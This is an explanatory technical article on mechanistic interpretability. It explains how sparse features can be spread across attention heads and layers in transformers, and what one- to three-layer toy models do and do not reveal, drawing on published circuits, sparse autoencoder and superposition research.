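# Why sparse features can span several attention heads and layers in deep transformers, and what shallow models leave out

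## What does it mean for a feature to span heads and layers?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its learned weights and the activations they produce on a given input. Most of this work studies transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers usually describe a transformer's internal state as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "the text is about France".

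In the simplest case, a single component in one layer computes a feature, and the rest of the network uses the result. But large models have many layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each with many components working side by side, and nothing in the architecture confines a feature to one of them. Researchers who say a feature "spans" heads or layers can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. These meanings differ in which components add what to a running sum, so this section explains the sum first.

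### A layer as an addition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. A layer has two blocks, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its action as

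$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell$ is the stream leaving it. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each block.) Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\Big).$$

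The stream at any depth is the token embedding $h_0$ plus everything the blocks have added so far. A block can't overwrite the stream, so to remove something it has to add its negative.

The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads running in parallel, and head $r$ adds to the token at position $t$ the vector

$$o^r_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^r_{t,s}\, W^r_O W^r_V\, h_s .$$

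The weights $A^r_{t,s}$ measure how much the head attends to each source position $s$. A softmax computes them from the scores $h_t^\top (W_Q^r)^\top W_K^r\, h_s$, so they sum to one over $s$. The matrix product $(W_Q^r)^\top W_K^r$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_O^r W_V^r$, called the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. For example, at the last word of "She flew to Lyon and", a head's QK circuit might give "Lyon" a high score, and its OV circuit might turn the vector at "Lyon" into an output that promotes "France".

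The block's output is the sum $\sum_r o^r_t$. Heads in the same layer do not receive one another's outputs, and later layers receive only the total, without any indication of which head contributed which part.

The MLP works on each token separately, through a row of neurons. Apart from a constant, its output is also a sum over neurons, $\sum_n \sigma(w_n \cdot h + b_n)\,u_n$. Neuron $n$ takes the dot product of the stream $h$ with its input weights $w_n$, adds a bias $b_n$, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ (in the simplest case ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero). It then multiplies its output vector $u_n$ by the result and adds this to the output.

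### Features, sparsity and superposition

The usual working assumption is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

with $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ its strength on this input and $b$ a constant. Features are sparse when only a few of the $f_i$ differ from zero on any one token. Few sentences are about France, DNA and JavaScript at once.

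Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if changing its strength also changes the model's behaviour in the matching way; correlation alone is not enough. They treat single directions as a useful approximation of features, since researchers have found representations that do not reduce to single directions.

Sparsity lets a model store more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. France is $(1, 0)$, DNA is $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$ and JavaScript is $(-0.5,\ -0.87)$. A token about France at strength 2 has the activation $(2, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Applying a ReLU gives 2, 0 and 0, the exact strengths of the three features.

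If France and DNA are both active at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ and the readout is 0.5, 0.5, 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel to $(0, 0)$ and no decoder can distinguish the token from one with no active features. The severity of the problem depends on how often features are active together. If each is active independently on 1 percent of tokens, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000. At 50 percent, they coincide on half of all tokens, which is too often for the scheme to work.

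The residual stream may be crowded in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have already written to the stream. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, however. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but such neurons can also arise when there are fewer features than neurons.

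### Sparse autoencoders, L0 and MSE

In a trained model nobody hands over the list of directions. The standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sparse sum. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d ,$$

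and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

Each entry of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in $x$. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the first term and measures how much of the activation the sum misses. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per token. Although L0 is the quantity of interest, the loss penalises total activity instead, because a count of active latents has zero slope almost everywhere and so provides no useful gradient for training.

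Neither MSE nor L0 means much alone, as the plane with three features shows. A dictionary holding the three true directions reconstructs every one-feature token with an MSE of 0 and an L0 of 1. A dictionary holding the four axis directions (right, left, up, down) also reaches an MSE of 0, but needs two latents for each DNA or JavaScript token. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the true directions here. In real activations the true directions are unknown, so a latent is only a candidate feature of the model and may be an artefact of the dictionary.

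A standard SAE is also trained on activations from only one site in one layer. If a separate SAE is trained at each of 20 layers, a "France" latent may appear in all 20 dictionaries. Those latents could reflect 20 separate computations by the model or a single one.

### Four claims about one feature

Let $d$ be the France direction, scaled to length 1, and follow the final token of a passage about a trip to Lyon. The strength of France there is $d \cdot h_\ell$, and because the stream is a sum, this number splits exactly into contributions:

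$$d \cdot h_\ell = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_r d \cdot o^r_k + d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}_k\Big).$$

Here are five invented records of such contributions, for a model in which France first appears in layer 8. The last two are cases of rewriting.

| What happens | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Strength after layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads share the writing | 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
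| Three layers build it jointly | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One block writes it, and later layers leave it alone | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One block writes it, and later layers amplify it | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One block writes it, and a later layer rotates it | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Three heads with nonzero entries may share one feature, or they may carry narrower features whose outputs happen to point the same way. For example, one head might respond to cities and another to landmarks, so a text that mentions both Lyon and the Eiffel Tower would activate both. A text that mentions only Lyon can separate these cases. If all three heads still contribute, they jointly produce one feature. Attention superposition is a stronger claim because it also requires each head to take part in other behaviours, which can only be tested with texts about other subjects.

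Weights alone can at most suggest that a feature spans several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's attention weights into simple components and finds that most of the query and key components have nonzero weight in every head of their layer. The paper calls this evidence indirect, because a component can have weight in every head without the heads computing anything together.

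Several layers can build one feature together, even though layers run in order. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) explains that two successive layers are almost parallel branches, because both add to the same stream. The difference is one extra connection from the earlier layer to the later one. Suppose recognising France takes one step of computation and the model has many layers to spare. Some neurons in layer 8 can do part of that step and some in layers 9 and 10 can do the rest, all working from the same clues. This is cross-layer superposition, at least if the neurons also help compute other features.

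*Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) proposes a general test of whether layers depend on one another. Apply two layers together, then subtract what each does on its own. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are their updates, what remains is

$$g_2\big(h + g_1(h)\big) - g_2(h),$$

the change in the second layer's update due to the first. For layers working in parallel it is zero.

A feature is **carried** when a single block writes it and later layers leave it unchanged. If a block at layer 8 writes the France feature, the feature persists because a vector added to a sum stays in the sum. Finding it at layer 20 is therefore not evidence that any layer after 8 worked on it, even if many per-layer dictionaries contain it. Ideally, every later block's measured contribution to the feature would be zero. In practice the contributions will not be exactly zero, because feature directions overlap and a block that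 writes about DNA also shifts the France readout a little. A researcher has to decide how small a contribution must be to count as zero.

Later layers may amplify a feature, weaken it or change its direction. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of weakening in neurons and heads whose weights look suited to reading something from the residual stream and writing back its negative.

Amplification and joint building have identical rows in the table, so recordings alone can't distinguish them. An experimenter can distinguish them by removing layer 8's contribution of 0.4 along the France direction before layer 9 reads the stream. Layers 9 and 10 will still add their 0.6 if they were working in parallel with layer 8 from the same clues, but if they were amplifying its contribution, they will have nothing to amplify and the total will fall to zero. It is important to remove only the France component,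 since layer 9 may depend on layer 8 for unrelated reasons. Even then, later layers sometimes compensate for a removed part (researchers call this the hydra effect), which could make amplification look like joint building.

Whether a feature stays the same when a layer rotates it depends on how we define a feature. Suppose layer 10 reads France at $(1, 0)$ and adds $(-0.5,\ 0.87)$. The stream now holds $(0.5,\ 0.87)$, a vector of the same length turned by 60 degrees. A readout along the old direction falls by half, though the model may have lost no information. If a feature *is* a direction, the rotated vector is a different feature, and feature drift is impossible by definition. Lindsey and colleagues instead count two directions in different layers as one feature when they are active on the same inputs. That allows drift, but risks merging two distinct features that always occur together.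 An intervention helps here too. If we remove France before layer 10 and the new direction still becomes active, layer 10 computed France from other information instead of rotating the old direction.

One feature can span heads and layers in several of these ways. For example, three heads might first write it together, two MLPs then amplify it, ten layers leave it unchanged, and a late layer rotate it. The useful question for a given model is therefore how much of each occurs.

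It is still an open question whether several layers build a feature jointly. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary trained on all layers of an 18-layer model at once, and found many features that strengthen gradually over several layers and change direction as they do. They note that this is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but equally consistent with one layer writing a feature and the next amplifying it. Distinguishing the two would require a circuit analysis, which traces how components affect each other, and they had not done one.

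It is even less clear why features would spread this way, if they do. Existing superposition theory addresses how many features fit into one layer of a given width, and Shi and colleagues found no published bound for features spread over several layers.

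## What can models of one to three layers show, and what do they leave out?

Researchers worked out much of the theory of features on models with one or two layers, because they can write out everything such a model computes. But a model this small has few attention heads and layers for a feature to span. Some findings from shallow models carry over to deep ones, but some questions about deep models don't arise in shallow ones.

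### Paths through one layer

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention but no MLPs, starting from a model with no layers. This model turns the current token into a vector, then turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For the current token $x_t$, the logits are $W_U W_E\, x_t$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The model can only learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

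One attention layer adds a term for each head $r$:

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_r \sum_{s\le t} A^r_{t,s}\; W_U W^r_O W^r_V W_E\, x_s .$$

Each term is a path from tokens to logits. One path bypasses the heads, and every other path runs through exactly one of them. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion". To make the terms simple, they freeze the attention weights. They run the model once on a text, record every $A^r_{t,s}$, and run it again with the recorded values. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the paths' contributions add up.

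The path through a head links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram. Most heads in their one-layer models mainly copied, meaning that they raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared. By their measure, this was true of 10 of the 12 heads in one model.

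A single head can't represent an arbitrary set of skip-trigrams, because where it attends depends on the first two tokens, while what it promotes depends only on the first. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the weights. Two heads could avoid the error by handling one phrase each. A head may also have zero weight on a skip-trigram only because another head already promotes it. So even in a one-layer model, the weights of a single head don't reliably show what the layer does.

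Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer model as a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams that one can read off the weights. This isn't quite right, because one-layer models can do more than that. Suppose there are only four texts: "very good so smile", "not bad so smile", "very bad so frown" and "not good so frown". The model has to predict the last word. A table of skip-trigrams gives each earlier word a fixed score in favour of "smile", and the scores have to satisfy

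$$v + g > 0,\qquad n + b > 0,\qquad v + b < 0,\qquad n + g < 0$$

for "very", "good", "not" and "bad". The first two conditions imply that $v+g+n+b$ is positive and the last two that it is negative, so no table works. (A constant score from "so" changes nothing.)

Two attention heads can together promote "smile" after "very good" or "not bad", and "frown" after "very bad" or "not good". The first head attends almost entirely to "not" if that word is present, and copies nothing from it. If "not" is absent, the head attends to "good" or "bad" and promotes "smile" or "frown" accordingly. "Very" switches off the second head in the same way. If "very" is absent, that head promotes "frown" after "good" and "smile" after "bad". This works because the softmax makes tokens compete for a fixed total of attention. Freezing the attention weights hides this competition, because it fixes the outcome for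 one particular text. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence in a footnote but don't follow it up. How well skip-trigrams approximate a one-layer model trained on real language is an empirical question.

### Paths and induction in two layers

With frozen attention, each layer multiplies the sequence of vectors by "1 plus the sum of its heads", where the 1 stands for skipping the layer. Let $a_r$ be the heads of the first layer and $b_q$ those of the second. Then

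$$\Big(1 + \sum_q b_q\Big)\Big(1 + \sum_r a_r\Big) = 1 + \sum_r a_r + \sum_q b_q + \sum_{q,r} b_q a_r .$$

The last sum contains a path for every pair of heads. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern (the product of the two) and its own OV matrix. With $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers, the same expansion gives $(1+H)^L$ paths. For 12 heads per layer the numbers are:

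| Layers | Paths | Through no head | Through one head | Through two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 169 | 1 | 24 | 144 |
| 12 | about 2.3 × 10¹³ | 1 | 144 | nearly all |

About three quarters of the paths in the 12-layer model run through 11 or 12 heads. A researcher can read 13 paths, and perhaps 169, but not 23 trillion. The count also leaves out any MLPs, because their nonlinearity prevents the model from being expanded into separate paths through them.

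There are many paths, but most may contribute almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model by limiting how many heads a path could contain. They froze the attention weights and first let no head write to the residual stream, which leaves only the direct path. They then let each head write only what it had computed from the token embeddings alone, which adds the single-head paths. The remaining difference between this model's loss and the full model's loss is the contribution of paths through pairs of heads, which was small. They suspected that pairs would matter more in larger models.

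Early heads can also influence where later heads attend, which frozen attention leaves out entirely. In the two-layer model this turned out to be the important kind of interaction. It produces **induction heads**, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, later, "Mrs" again:

1. At each position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes what it finds there into the stream. The vector at "Dursley" now also holds the information "the token before me was Mrs".
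2. At the second "Mrs", a second-layer head looks for positions with exactly that information. Its QK circuit gives "Dursley" a high score.
3. The head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" and raises its probability as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this in the same way, because its heads compute their scores before any head has written its output. Elhage and colleagues checked the mechanism on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

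The researchers first reported that the induction heads in this model depended on a single head in the layer before. After they fixed a bug in their code, the measurements showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Even in this model, which they had chosen for its simplicity, one behaviour draws on several heads across two layers, and they initially missed part of it. The information "the token before me was Mrs" is also about as simple as a carried feature can be, because one layer writes it and the next layer uses it.

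### Features in a one-layer model with an MLP

Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study a transformer with one attention block and one MLP of 512 neurons. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens and the SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

The latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons. An annotator, who did not know which was which, scored samples of both on how well a single explanation fitted them. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. For example, one latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active. No single neuron does the same; the most similar one responds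 to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction to measure how much of the MLP the dictionary captured. This preserved 79 percent of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, measured as the reduction in the model's loss. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5 percent. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its counterpart in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which suggests that the latents aren't just accidents of one training run.

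Persistence can't arise in this model. The MLP is the last block, so its output goes straight to the logits. Apart from layer normalisation, a feature with direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$ adds

$$f_i\; W_U W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

to the logits, where $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the output weights of the neurons. Each feature therefore has a fixed list of tokens that it makes more or less likely. No later layer exists that could amplify the feature, rotate it or even leave it alone. Bricken and colleagues point out that this direct link to the logits favours features that are single directions, and that their results may for this reason be less likely to hold in deeper models. They took some reassurance from other researchers, who had found interpretable directions in models with several layers.

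Even in a one-layer model, though, a feature can be spread over two places. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary research notes, Brian Chen and Chris Olah describe a one-layer model they trained to keep most neurons inactive. One neuron responded to three unrelated kinds of text: "it's", "and/", and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron was active to distinguish them, yet the model made sensible predictions for each.

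The model could distinguish the three cases because the residual stream still contains the current token. In an invented example, the neuron adds 4 to the logits of both "been" (which can follow "it's") and "these" (which can follow "many of"). If the current token is "of", the direct path might subtract 4 from the logit of "been" and leave "these" unchanged, so only the right continuation gains. The neuron and the residual stream together can therefore hold a distinction that the neuron alone lacks. An SAE that reads only the MLP activations would probably miss it, since the three cases look alike there.

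Anthropic thinks this may be a case of cross-layer superposition. The example may not generalise, because the pressure to keep neurons inactive may itself have moved the distinction into the residual stream. The notes' suggested open problems for outside researchers include building a toy language model with cross-layer superposition.

The notes also describe SAEs trained on the MLP activations of an 8-layer transformer. Features in the final layer looked much like those of the one-layer model. They responded to simple things, often a single token, and predicted plausible next tokens. Earlier layers had more abstract features, such as ones for causes of death or conflicts between people, and layers 4 to 6 seemed to have the most abstract ones. The team had not surveyed the features carefully and had mostly looked for ones relevant to safety. Still, the comparison suggests that a one-layer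 model is a reasonable guide to the last layer of a deeper model but a poor guide to its middle layers.

The published examples include two features described as body language and embodied emotions, one in layer 5 and one in layer 6. Each layer's neurons compute their own activations, so this is more than a vector persisting in the residual stream. But separate dictionaries for each layer can't show whether layer 6 amplifies layer 5's feature or helps to build it, and the question doesn't arise in a one-layer model.

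### Misleading components in a bracket language

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* whether examining one component at a time reveals how a model solves a task. They used strings of brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A programmer would predict a closing bracket by keeping a stack of open brackets and matching the most recent one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seem to do this by attending to the last unmatched open bracket.

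Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, nested up to four deep. All the models reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not show the stack-like pattern. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was about 2.2, against 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When they fixed the first layer's output to one simple encoding of bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variation between models therefore depended on the first layer's output being free to vary.

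They also proved why so many patterns work. Assume that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, and let $u_{\text{open}}$ and $u_{\text{close}}$ be what a matched pair contributes to the second layer's attention output before normalisation. Under mild further conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

$$u_{\text{open}} + u_{\text{close}} = 0 .$$

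If the pair instead leaves a remainder $c$, inserting $\beta$ such pairs into a string changes the output from $v$ to $v + \beta c$. As $\beta$ grows, the normalised output approaches the direction of $c$, and the information in $v$ about the last unmatched bracket disappears.

Uniform attention can meet this condition. Matched pairs cancel in the sum, unmatched brackets remain, and the feed-forward network after the attention picks out the right one. Models that Wen and colleagues forced to attend uniformly reached over 99 percent accuracy, but their attention patterns alone show no trace of the bracket structure.

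They use a different argument for larger models. Suppose one transformer has $L$ layers, and a second, wider one has $4L$ layers and random weights. With high probability, setting some of the large model's weights to zero is enough to make it imitate the small one. Half of its layers then imitate the small model, and the other half pass their input through nearly unchanged. These idle layers can be at any depth, so any given weight matrix might belong to one of them. Two large models can therefore behave differently and still share that matrix exactly.

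This proves that such models exist, but not that training produces them. It also applies only to methods that examine a single matrix, and Wen and colleagues say it doesn't contradict work that traces whole circuits. Researchers have to trace whole circuits anyway to study features that span several components.

### What theorems about learning cover

A network may be able to represent a solution that training never finds. Theorems about feature learning are meant to show that training does find it, and proving them requires very simple settings. A standard test is sparse XOR, where the input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $1$ or $-1$, and the label is $y = -x_i x_j$ for two unknown positions $i$ and $j$. Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the network has to learn which pair determines it.

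Earlier theorems show that two-layer feed-forward networks can learn this with a number of parameters roughly proportional to $d$. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, prove that a transformer with one layer and two heads needs far fewer. Their model computes

$$f(x) = -\Big(\sum_k \gamma_k x_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \tilde\gamma_k x_k\Big),$$

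where $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ are the attention weights of the two heads. Each position $k$ has a random vector $v_k$, and each head has a query vector $\theta$ that determines its weights through a softmax of $v_k \cdot \theta$. If the vectors have at least $(\log d)^4$ dimensions and the learning rate is large enough, then with high probability a single training step makes one head focus on $i$ and the other on $j$. The error on every input then shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows.

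The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Training changes only the two query vectors. The position vectors stay frozen, attention doesn't depend on the values of the inputs, and the final multiplication is built in. The two heads start out pointing in opposite directions, and the main theorem uses the exact average gradient over all inputs, though a separate result covers finite samples. The formula also has a slot for each of the two numbers, so it is expected that each head ends up with one role. The theorem doesn't show whether heads would divide a feature among themselves in an architecture that also allowed other solutions.

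Han and Ghoshdastidar explain that many earlier proofs replace softmax attention with something simpler because it is hard to analyse during training. Depth makes the analysis harder. In their model, the vectors that the heads match against stay fixed, but in a two-layer transformer, the second layer matches against the first layer's output, which changes at every step. The first layer's gradient also depends on how the second layer currently uses that output. An argument about one step from a random start does not cover this interaction between layers.

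In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) proves a lower bound on the number of layers a transformer needs to follow a chain of references, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". He assumes that a position can attend to another only if the two already share some information, and that it then retrieves everything stored there. Under these assumptions, the number of items a position has collected can at most triple with each layer, and a chain of $D$ steps needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers. For example, five steps need at least three layers.

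Enough layers do not guarantee learning, however. Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers on chains of three steps, and none learned the task when he graded only the final answer. Models did learn when he also asked for the intermediate items. His trained models are useful here because they are deep but simple enough to examine by hand, and they exhibit several things that shallow models leave out:

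- Spare depth. Three heads are enough for a chain of three steps. Muşat trained three 12-layer models with one head per layer on this task, and each used four heads while most of the others did nothing useful. An induction head in a two-layer model already needs both layers. Spare layers are one proposed reason why a deep network might build a feature gradually.
- Long-lived features. In a 24-layer model, an induction mechanism formed from heads in layers 14 and 21. What layer 14 writes has to remain usable through the six layers in between. In a two-layer model, the next layer is also the last.
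- Repeated rewriting. One layer has to write a feature, another has to change it, and a third has to read the new version. Three layers therefore allow a single rewrite that a later layer can use, and every further rewrite in sequence takes another layer.
- Many equivalent routes. The three 12-layer models all solved the task with very small errors, but apart from the first useful head their circuits were very different. The 24-layer model even had several paths between the same positions. Two-layer models can also differ widely, as the bracket language shows, but they have far fewer places to put the same step.

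## Why can one feature be divided among several attention heads?

Later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, so it makes no difference to the rest of the model whether a feature comes from one head or several. It is less clear whether a layer ever *has to* divide its features because it has more of them to compute than it has heads. Researchers have studied this mostly in toy models and disagree about what some of those models show.

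### Many divisions with the same total

Suppose two heads have the same attention pattern $A$, and call their OV matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$. Together they add to position $t$ the vector

$$\sum_s A_{t,s} M_1 h_s + \sum_s A_{t,s} M_2 h_s = \sum_s A_{t,s}\,(M_1+M_2)\,h_s .$$

Only the sum $M_1 + M_2$ matters. For example, let the sum be a matrix $M$ that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If both heads attend only to a token with the vector $(1, 3)$, they have to add $(2, 3)$ between them. Here are four ways to do it:

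| Division of $M$ | Head 1 adds | Head 2 adds | First coordinate without head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 does everything | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Each head does half | (1, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | 1 |
| Each head writes one coordinate | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 2 |
| Head 1 writes three times too much and head 2 cancels the excess | (6, 9) | (−4, −6) | 6 |

If the first coordinate represents France, a researcher who removes head 2 could conclude that the head contributes nothing to that feature, supplies half of it, or suppresses it, even though the intact layer computes the same function in all four cases.

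The model's loss is also the same in all four cases, so any preference among them has to come from something else in training. One candidate is weight decay, which penalises squared weights. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, uses the fact that penalising the squared weights of two matrices amounts to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product. By this measure, the OV penalty is 3 in each of the first three rows and 15 in the last. Weight decay therefore discourages cancellation. It doesn't favour one head over two on the OV side, but it does on the QK side, because a second head needs its own weights to produce the same pattern.

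One head may also have too little capacity for a behaviour. A head compresses the $d$ numbers of the residual stream to $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers and then expands them to $d$ again, so its OV matrix can carry at most $d_{\text{head}}$ independent directions. A behaviour that moves more directions than this between the same tokens needs at least two heads.

When two heads have different attention patterns, there are fewer ways to divide a feature between them, because moving part of an OV matrix from one head to the other changes the output wherever the patterns differ. But their combined output can depend on the tokens in a way that you can't see in either head's pattern alone.

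### Skip-trigrams with a shared first token

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed that attention heads might store more behaviours than there are heads, much as a layer can store more features than it has neurons. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens, except that certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The skip-trigrams all began with the same token, for example:

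- 0 … 1 → 4
- 0 … 2 → 5
- 0 … 3 → 6

As with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", a single head can't distinguish these cases, because it writes the same vector whenever it attends to 0. The researchers call such skip-trigrams OV-incoherent.

Two heads can each handle one of these skip-trigrams, and together they can handle a third if their outputs add and cancel. For example, when attending to 0, head A could add $(3, -3, 2)$ to the logits of 4, 5 and 6, and head B could add $(-3, 3, 2)$. When a head doesn't attend to 0, it attends to a token from which it copies nothing.

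| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Logits of 4, 5 and 6 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (3, −3, 2) | 4 |
| 2 | B | (−3, 3, 2) | 5 |
| 3 | A and B | (0, 0, 4) | 6 |

The numbers in this example are invented, but Mathwin and colleagues describe a two-head scheme of this kind in *Gated Attention Blocks*. Neither head alone contains the skip-trigram that ends in 6. If a researcher removes head B, the model predicts 4 after "0 … 3", as if it had learned a wrong rule.

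When a toy model had more of these skip-trigrams than heads, Anthropic found that each one was spread over at least two heads. This looked like superposition, but the researchers didn't yet know what algorithm the model was using.

They worked it out two months later on a simpler model with two heads. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah describe an algorithm that handles a large number of such skip-trigrams with zero loss:

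- A copying head always attends from the current token to itself and promotes the token that would complete the skip-trigram. At 1 it promotes 4 and at 2 it promotes 5, whether or not a 0 came before.
- A negative copying head attends to 0 if there is one, and copies nothing from it. If there is no 0, this head attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the copying head writes.

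If the text contains a 0, only the promotion remains. If it doesn't, the two outputs cancel and every next token is equally likely, which is correct for random text. This relies on tokens competing for attention, as in the "not bad so smile" example.

Two heads are enough here for three skip-trigrams or three hundred, as long as each head has enough dimensions to distinguish the current tokens. One head would be enough if the direct path from the current token to the logits were also trainable, because that path could replace the copying head.

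The trained models divided the work less neatly than this, with each head taking a share of the skip-trigrams. But the researchers wrote that they "no longer feel certain" that attention head superposition was the best description of their example.

### Two heads that divide the source tokens

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for a different reason for heads to share work. In their task, the model always answers at a final 0 token, but the answer depends on two earlier tokens together. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from 1 to 4 (possibly the same one twice) among noise tokens from 5 to 11, and the model has to report which of the ten possible unordered pairs occurred.

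A one-layer model with two heads learned to do this with perfect accuracy. Each head attends almost entirely to the signal token that is highest in a fixed ranking, and the two heads have opposite rankings. From highest to lowest, head 0's ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1's is 1, 4, 3, 2. If the signal tokens differ, the heads therefore always attend to different ones.

When a text contains 3 and 4, head 0 attends to 3, which it would not do if the text contained a 2. It can therefore promote the pairs (3, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4) and leave out (3, 2). Head 1 attends to 4, which means the text has no 1, so it promotes (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). Only the pair of 3 and 4 gets support from both heads. The trained model's outputs are less tidy but follow this scheme. Each head's output thus depends on tokens it doesn't attend to, and it takes both heads to produce each correct answer.

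A commenter on the post objected that neither this model nor Anthropic's first one shows superposition in the usual sense. Anthropic's original task doesn't require more heads than the model has, because a copying head and a negative copying head solve it exactly. The task seemed to need more only because the researchers counted skip-trigrams, which are not the natural parts of what a one-layer transformer computes. A model may spread an algorithm over several heads simply because it uses an algorithm the researcher hasn't thought of.

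The commenter also showed that a single head can solve Greenspan and Wynroe's task. The head attends equally to all signal tokens. Each signal token adds 3 to the logit of the pair in which it occurs twice, and 2 to the logit of each other pair that contains it. For a text with 3 and 4, the pair (3, 4) gets 4, the pairs (3, 3) and (4, 4) get 3, and the rest get at most 2. (Averaging instead of adding halves all these numbers and doesn't change the order.)

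One author replied and largely agreed, having come to think that interference between heads, or a behaviour spread over several of them, isn't enough for true superposition. The author also confirmed that one head is enough when $d_{\text{head}}$ is at least 4, which lets it keep the four signal tokens apart. But two heads with only one dimension each also solved the task perfectly, which the author considered less trivial. Two heads with four or more dimensions still learned the opposite rankings, although a simpler solution was available.

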